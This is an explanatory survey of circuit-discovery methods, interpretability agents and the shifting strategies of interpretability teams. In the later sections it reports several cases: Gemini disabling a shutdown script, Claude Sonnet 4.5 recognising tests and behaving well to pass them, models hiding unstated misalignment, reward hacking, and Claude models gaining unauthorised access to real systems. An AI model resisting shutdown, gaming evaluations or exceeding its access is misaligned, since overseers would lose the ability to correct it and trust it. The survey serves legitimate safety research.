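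The distance in step 4 is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the divergence is 0.100 so far and τ is 0.01. If removing a connection raises it to 0.103, ACDC drops that connection. If removing the next one raises it from 0.103 to 0.150, ACDC keeps that connection.

ACDC handles backups differently from ordinary patching because it keeps earlier removals in place. Suppose either of two connections is enough for the task. Removing the first does no harm, so ACDC drops it, and the second then becomes essential. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two connections, and the order of the tests determines which. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

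On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC was worse at finding heads that lower the right answer's score. In the Mary and John task, it found these heads, called negative name movers, only with a very small threshold, and not at all when it used the logit difference as its measure. Its results also varied a lot with the threshold, the measure and the type of ablation.

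### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. *Attribution patching* avoids this by using gradients, which show how fast the measure changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (altered activation − intact activation) · gradient at the intact activation

Suppose a component's output is (2, 1) on the intact prompt and (0, 2) on the altered one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.3). The estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.3, so patching this component should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. A *backward pass*, which works through the layers in reverse, gives the gradients for all activations at once. Two ordinary runs (*forward passes*) and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every component in the network.

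In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used this estimate to score connections, a method called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). They ranked the connections by the size of their scores and compared the ranking with circuits that people had found by hand. EAP matched those circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

This success was surprising because the estimates were poor. In a small transformer that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large on average. A ranking based on poor estimates can still be useful if the most important connections come near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits used to judge the rankings are also imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most of the network and then running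 ACDC on what remains, which worked better than EAP alone.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

A gradient describes how the measure changes only very near the intact activation. Suppose the measure equals the activation a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 above that. If a is 2 on the intact prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0. But the measure is flat at a = 2, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

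Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their method, *EAP-IG* (EAP with integrated gradients), mixes the token embeddings of the intact prompt, z, and the altered prompt, z′:

score = (altered activation − intact activation) · (1/m) Σₖ gradient at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

The sum runs from k = 1 to m, and they use m = 5. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the blend, the five values of a are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to the true effect of −1.

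The averaging also allows KL divergence to be used as the measure. Plain EAP can't rank anything with this measure because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the intact prompt is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many of the tasks. Exact patching of each connection still did better than EAP-IG on some tasks. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a published one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. They therefore argue that measuring overlap with known circuits, as Syed and colleagues did, can't replace testing faithfulness.

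Blending prompts doesn't remove every source of error. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two reasons attribution patching misses important components. First, when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its query or key has almost no effect, although a full patch might redirect the attention completely. They recompute the attention exactly in such cases. Second, large positive and negative effects can cancel out in the gradient, so they randomly switch off parts of the backward pass to expose those effects. To estimate what the method still misses, they patch random groups of low-scoring components.

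### Speed and accuracy on a shared benchmark

These methods differ enormously in cost. The range for ACDC in this table comes from ten tasks that Khadka (2026) ran in *MechRL*:

| Method | Computation needed | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | one forward pass per connection | 32,491 forward passes |
| ACDC | one forward pass per connection tested | 3,401 to 19,940 forward passes |
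| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass | the same |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | one gradient for each step | 5 gradients |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | one gradient for each step in each layer | 60 gradients |

ACDC needs fewer runs than exact patching because it can skip the inputs of any component that no longer connects to the circuit. EAP needs the same number of passes no matter how many connections a model has, although each pass takes longer in a larger model.

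Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of search methods in *MIB*, using the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They tested the methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and kept part of the test data private. They also trained a transformer to use a known circuit. The first four columns below give the circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. The last column gives the chance that a connection in the known circuit ranks above one outside it, where 1 is best.

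| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Mary and John | Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | Llama-3.1-8B, harder science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
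| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across the benchmark. On the harder science questions, plain EAP came closer to the model's behaviour, but no method got below 0.18. The near-perfect scores come mostly from the Mary and John task and arithmetic, which researchers have studied for years. The results don't include ACDC.

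Exact patching did badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, even though it measures effects without approximation error. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, a weakness that JuntaLearner is designed to avoid, so better estimates of single patches won't necessarily give better circuits.

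A competition later in 2025, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, produced modest improvements (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a method that learns which connections to prune, which raised the circuit performance ratio on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. But a ratio so far above 1 reflects overshoot, and the circuits' distance from the model's behaviour stayed at 0.03. A second team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. This gave some of the lowest distances in the competition, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

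### Correcting the linear estimate

Attribution patching assumes that the measure changes along a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate how far the true effect bends away from that line. If δ is the change in the activation, then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes. Suppose the measure is 3a − a² and patching moves a from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 2. The gradient at 0 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative is −2, so the second term is ½ × (−2) = −1, and adding it gives the correct answer of 2. The correction is exact here because the measure has no powers of a higher than a².

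Calculating the whole matrix would be far too slow, but the correction needs only its product with δ, which takes one extra backward pass. A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps and correct each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

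Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects in each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
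| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction almost eliminates the error in some cases but barely helps with facts, where the original estimates are worst. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change in the activations was too large.

The correction also gives up some of the speed of attribution patching, because researchers have to calculate it separately for each head. On models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, one correction per head took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours of GPU time per task. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest correcting only the doubtful estimates, using the score

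reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |uncorrected estimate|

In the example, the reliability score is 1/3, just above the suggested cut-off of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that cut-off caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the components above a lower cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting everything, with 28% of the computation. Head 4.11 in the Mary and John circuit has the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th without correction. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

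All these figures use exact single patches as the ground truth. The correction can't detect a backup head that acts only when another head is missing, because detecting it would require a separate term for every pair of components.

### Learning how to search

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch on every new task. Khadka instead trained a single program on many tasks to see whether it could learn a general way of pruning. The program, *MechRL*, uses reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* learns to choose actions that earn a higher reward. It works on GPT-2 small as follows:

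1. EAP-IG ranks all the connections, and the policy starts with the top 3,000.
2. At each step, the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, removes everything that leaves one component, or stops.
3. One forward pass measures how faithful the remaining circuit is.
4. The policy earns a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if its faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of the Mary and John task, completing a range of years, and completing Python documentation. He then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours, including gendered pronouns, acronyms and simple logic problems. The frozen policy's circuit for gendered pronouns had a faithfulness of 0.997 and included all seven components named in earlier research. Its circuit for a simple syllogism had a faithfulness of only 0.826 and contained 1,175 connections.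 Briefly training the policy further on that task raised faithfulness to 0.920 and cut the circuit to 290 connections.

A policy trained from scratch on a new task for more than twice as long usually produced larger circuits than the original policy did, with a median of 1.65 times as many connections. So the original policy learned something about pruning that applies to other tasks. It also does more than copy EAP-IG's ranking. A circuit of the same size based on the ranking would have left out 30 to 50% of the connections the policy kept, and removing those connections reduced faithfulness on nine of ten tasks.

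Even so, ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks. The numbers below are connections in a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a range of years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

The learned policy doesn't yet save computation overall. It uses about 2,500 forward passes per task, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000. It would have to be used on about 100 new tasks to make up for that. The extra training that gives its best circuits requires another 40,000 passes per task, more than ACDC needs. The policy also depends on EAP-IG to narrow the set of connections it chooses from. Khadka left out the task of continuing repeated sequences because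 a faithful circuit required a starting set of about 16,000 connections, too many for the policy to handle.

All of these programs still need someone to choose a behaviour and write prompts for it. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that at least doesn't need a contrasting prompt during the search. It did about as well as the EAP methods or better on twelve tasks, but they tested it only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

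### Agents that explain a known circuit

A search program returns a list of components, such as "head 9.9", and the connections between them, but does not describe what they do. In 2026, several groups used agents built on large language models to work out those descriptions. An agent can choose an experiment, run it, read the result and decide what to try next.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from published studies. The circuits ranged from 8 attention heads that complete acronyms in GPT-2 small to 64 that track objects in LLaMA-7B. For each component, the agent could view attention patterns, run activation patching and translate internal states into likely next words. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. Claude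 then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but overall it did no better than a much simpler *one-shot* system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The agent designed sensible follow-up tests, such as replacing people with companies in the Mary and John sentences, but these earned no credit because the score measured only agreement with the published answer.

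Agreement with published answers was also an unreliable measure. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task and usually avoided the published terms, so the researchers could easily have missed the problem. For other circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible explanation from the task alone.

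To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions of those results. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The systems therefore needed some real evidence to do well, so memory alone can't explain their accuracy. The small effect of moderate noise is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or found the pattern despite the noise.

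The published explanations could be wrong too. Researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent would have lost marks for questioning the label.

They therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that control where heads attend and, separately, the weights that control what heads copy. The average change in predictions served as the distance between two heads. A *silhouette score* measures whether a head is closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. If a head's average distance is 0.2 within its group and 0.3 to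 the nearest other group, its score is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.33.

For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. For the object-tracking circuit, the agent's groups averaged −0.13, well below the published groups' 0.17. This test measures only whether the heads in a group do the same job, so a group that does would score well even if the agent described the job incorrectly.

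### Circuits with a known answer

A fairer test needs circuits whose roles are certain and which the agent can't remember from a paper. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", and another flags words that suggest spam. Khan and colleagues labelled each of the circuits' 163 components with a short description and one of five broad roles, such as detecting a property or combining several values.

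Their agent, *HyVE*, examines a component's activations, forms a hypothesis and writes code to test it by patching or ablation. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times in all. They ran it with four language models and scored the descriptions with two AI judges, always counting the lower score:

| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
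|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The best figure for roles, 79%, is less impressive because one role covers 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 out of 1. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components.

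Most failures came after the agent had formed a hypothesis. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always fitted what the agent had observed, but the tests were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. In the spam example, one agent suggested that an MLP layer combines information from earlier tokens to detect spam. It planned to disable part of the layer and see whether performance fell, but performance could fall whether or not the layer uses earlier tokens.

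An agent can also give the right answer without testing anything. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's validation stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks, down from 83%. They also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, which identified as many as HyVE did when both used the same language model. But Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed from the examples without loading the model being studied. Its accuracy on these simple tasks is therefore weak evidence that it could establish a mechanism in a model whose circuit nobody knows.

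Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for adding three numbers. The circuit has ten components, some of them redundant. The researchers used their own interventions to write reference descriptions, and three people rated the agents' answers. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small transformers, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook components that only carry information about the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but the result suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

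### Automating the checks as well

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by automating the whole research process, including some of the checking. A central program coordinates four agents. The first proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. The second designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 standard methods. The third checks the results, and the fourth decides what to revise. People set the topic and can step in at any stage.

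The verification agent first checks whether the data and measures are reliable and whether each reported result comes from an experiment that the system completed. If the evidence supports a conclusion, the agent tests whether it holds with other methods, datasets or models. Results that fail go to the revision agent, which also gets an independent review from GPT-5.4. These checks address several weaknesses in the other studies, including conclusions not based on any experiment and results that depend on one set of prompts.

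In one case study, Mechanist looked for heads that separate facts from other people's beliefs. If a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model should answer differently when asked what James believes than when asked where the final is. In Pythia-1B, setting one head's output to zero cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on factual questions fell only from 78% to 71%. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on factual questions to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about beliefs to 100%.

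This is good evidence that the two kinds of question depend on different heads, but it doesn't identify a full circuit. Zero ablation can also do damage unrelated to a head's role, although the model's predictions on ordinary text changed little when Mechanist removed the first head. In a test on reproducing 16 existing papers, Mechanist ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code and an earlier AI research system. Reproducing a paper is a useful test of competence, but the model may already have learned the result, which is the weakness Haklay and colleagues found. The verification agent also runs on the same model as the agents it checks, Claude Opus 4.7, so it may miss the same errors.

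### Does the bottleneck move to checking?

Agents reduce the work of running experiments and suggesting explanations more than they reduce the work of checking those explanations. Suppose an agent labels 79% of components correctly and its errors are independent. In a circuit with 26 heads, like the Mary and John circuit, it would mislabel about five, and the chance of getting every head right would be about 0.2%. Someone would still have to find the errors, perhaps by repeating many of the experiments.

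AI judges can help when there is a correct answer to compare with. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges' scores agreed well with people's. A newly found circuit has no such answer, so its explanation has to be checked against the model under study. Descriptions of single neurons are easier to check because the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues used can score them directly. But a description such as "passes on which name is repeated" doesn't lead to a single obvious prediction, so someone has to turn it into an experiment that could prove it wrong. HyVE's agents were weakest at this step.

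These success rates probably understate what agents can do in December 2026, because developers have released stronger models since Haklay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Khan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and its rivals. Newer models are likely to make fewer of the coding errors that hurt GPT-5.4 in particular. But better code won't fix a test that fails to distinguish between two explanations, and a model trained on more recent papers may have memorized more of the published circuits. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants for now, and keeping their failed and unfinished experiments visible so a person can review them.

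## Deciding when a full circuit is worth the work

Finding circuits takes less work now that search programs and AI agents can help, but people still have to check the results, and many practical questions about a model can be answered without a circuit. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model is cheating may only need a reliable detector. The main alternatives to a circuit are changing the prompt, training a probe and using a steering vector.

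### Three cheaper methods

Changing the prompt is the quickest of these and is sometimes enough. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give an example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was simply putting the problems first, because it couldn't both finish them and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation. Finding a circuit for disabling the script would have taken much longer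 and probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

To detect a known property, a linear probe, the kind of classifier that beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at spotting harmful requests, multiplies the activation vector x by a list of learned weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

If w is (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), b is −1 and x is (2, 1, 3), the score is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4. A positive score means the probe has detected the property. In Llama-3.1-8B, computing the score takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the model takes about 16 billion.

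Probes take little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) while the model is still working. But a probe shows only that information about a property is present, not that the model uses it. A probe can also learn something narrower than the researcher intended. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

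*Steering* tests whether a property affects behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the property and takes the difference between the activations. Adding this *steering vector* on new prompts strengthens the property, and subtracting it weakens the property:

v = activation with the property − activation without it

steered activation = x − αv

If the two activations are (3, 1) and (1, 2), their difference v is (2, −1). Steering with a strength α of 1 subtracts v from an activation, so (4, 0) becomes (2, 1). This doesn't require knowing which components compute the property. But if the two prompts also differ in tone or subject, v will contain those differences too.

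| Question | Method to try first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt triggers the behaviour? | change the prompt, one detail at a time | what happens inside the model |
| Is the model in a state we can already recognise? | a probe | whether that state affects the output |
| Does a property affect the behaviour? | a steering vector | how the model computes the property, and what else the vector changes |
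| What is the model representing that nobody thought to look for? | SAE features, or descriptions of activations in words | whether the labels are right |
| By what steps does the model reach its answer? | a circuit | whether it takes the same steps on other kinds of prompt |

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

A 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much a steering vector can achieve. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

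Lindsey's team had no circuit for this behaviour and knew little about how the model recognised a test. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the years of research behind them.

The 8% figure is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave outside a test. The vector only partly removed the problem, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the vector caused bad behaviour for some unrelated reason. Some other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't make it more likely to commit blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. The outputs alone don't show which vector gives the right rate. A circuit linking the model's recognition of a test to its choice of action could help settle this, but Anthropic didn't need one to learn that its 0% figure was misleading.

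Later audits have used newer methods that also work without a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples. But training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and the researchers warn that a description may include things the activation doesn't contain, so they checked their findings with independent methods.

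### Questions that need a mechanism

A circuit is most useful for predicting what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. This was part of the field's original motivation. testingthewaters quotes the hope of Elhage and colleagues that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that don't yet exist. A probe alone can't anticipate a new problem, because it needs examples of that problem. The bracket-counting circuit led to a correct prediction about an untested situation, but in a small model doing a simple task. Nobody has used a circuit to predict a serious failure in a future model.

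Researchers may also need to look inside a model when two explanations fit its behaviour equally well but call for different responses. *Unlearning* methods, for example, train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. If the model then does badly on questions about the subject, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but fail to use it, in which case someone might be able to bring it back. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Comparing neurons was enough to reach this conclusion, so even a question about mechanism doesn't always require a full circuit.

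The same is true of a study in Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that a harmful framing cut a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 100% to 48.1%. They traced the drop to the model's attention and reversed most of it by steering a single feature linked to refusal. A behavioural test would have shown the drop but not its cause. But the repair was ordinary steering, and a refusal vector made from two contrasting prompts might have worked as well.

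Before starting on a circuit, a researcher can ask four questions:

- Have a changed prompt, a probe and a steering vector all failed to settle the matter?
- Would the explanations that remain lead to different decisions, such as retraining the model or releasing it?
- Is the behaviour narrow and regular enough for contrasting prompts?
- Will the answer apply widely enough to repay the work? An attribution graph takes hours and covers one token, and even the small circuits in weight-sparse models took about a researcher-day each.

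If the answer to any of these is no, a partial explanation is probably the better choice.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped aiming for the complete reverse engineering of neural networks. It now chooses problems by how much they could help to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and it prefers work that pays off within about ten years. Google DeepMind's post names five obstacles to the earlier aim:

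- Superposition, especially of features spread across layers, makes the parts of a network hard to separate.
- Models now produce long texts by random sampling, hold conversations over many turns and call outside tools, so there is much more computation to explain.
- SAEs and related methods still have large reconstruction errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
- Self-repair makes the results of patching and ablation hard to interpret.
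- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

These obstacles make a complete account laborious and perhaps impossible, but they don't rule out explaining particular behaviours. The team accepts that ambitious reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment. It calls this one bet among several, and argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on something else.

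The team also changed how it measures progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what reducing it would let people do. The team now uses *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is one example, because future models may be even better at recognising tests. For open-ended exploration, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

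The researchers start each task with the simplest method that could work, and develop new ones only when the standard ones fail. This rule doesn't exclude circuits. In the post, they recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for teams that already have the trained transcoders and software to produce them easily. They also welcome complex methods that beat simpler ones on a task. They are more sceptical of studies of toy models and GPT-2 small. Much of the best evidence about circuits comes from such models, but the researchers think these studies may reveal quirks that don't carry over to frontier models.

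One project they supervised shows what they mean by useful partial understanding. It compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. The base model could also reconsider steps reasonably well once given the word "Wait". The researchers therefore let the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should go back, and used a steering vector to make it do so. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result suggests that training partly taught the model *when* to use an ability it already had, although nobody had found the circuit for that ability.

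### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

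| | Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Anthropic (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it gave up | near-complete reverse engineering as the team's goal, reconstruction error as the measure of success, and SAEs as a priority | full understanding through interpretable parts as the team's primary focus |
| What it kept | work on activations, SAEs for exploration, and new methods where simple ones fail | basic research on how models think and generalise |
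| What it does now | tasks on current models that stand in for future safety problems | monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour |

The two teams stress different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with their own and others' progress in reverse engineering. Lindsey begins with the growing need for interpretability in everyday safety work. One concern is that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method used to explain Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore work less often in newer models. That strengthens the case for looking at activations,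 but not necessarily for tracing circuits.

Lindsey's other main concern is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

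Circuit analysis would be too slow for a search on this scale. At three hours per attribution graph, explaining just one token in each flagged transcript would take 27.6 million hours, or nearly 14,000 years of full-time work. But once a search has found a few serious cases, investigators want to know whether the model treated the target as real and what led it to continue. These questions are about the model's internal state, and studying four incidents closely is at least feasible.

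Anthropic still does basic research, and Lindsey's team is also studying model cognition at other levels of description. One of its tools is the J-lens, which reads out concepts without tracing how the model computed them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate readout to each cluster and gives little weight to readouts that work badly. Such a tool can show that an intermediate idea is present, but a researcher still has to intervene to find out whether the answer depends on it.

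### Do complex systems resist explanation part by part?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than either team. They recommend spending less on the field and assuming that it won't succeed, and they give three main arguments.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should start with higher-level patterns, as researchers do with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. This is a good reason to doubt that single components are always the right level of description, but it doesn't show that circuits can't be found, since researchers have already found some that predict a model's mistakes. The comparison with weather is also limited, because meteorologists have reliable equations for the behaviour of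 air in bulk, which let them ignore single molecules, and nobody has comparable equations for language models.

Their second argument is about size. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured everything the model does, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. This is a strong argument against a complete explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a circuit for one behaviour, which covers only a tiny part of what the weights do. Still, it explains why a circuit that works on average may be a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

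Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They cite *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the misleading neuron labels in BERT, the disappointing results for SAEs, and the analysis of Chinchilla, which they say took months of intensive work and still gave only a partial explanation. They describe the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent". This record mainly shows that interpretability has produced little for the effort involved, not that it can't succeed. It also includes several methods that were never meant to find circuits.

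Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend *representation engineering*, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he is not neutral, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit supports his view. Its steering vector was such a pattern, and it worked without an explanation of the mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much as before when whole layers are removed, and infer that studying individual parts reveals little. But the remaining layers may be compensating, as in self-repair, in which case the removed layers still matter.

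### The defence of the effort

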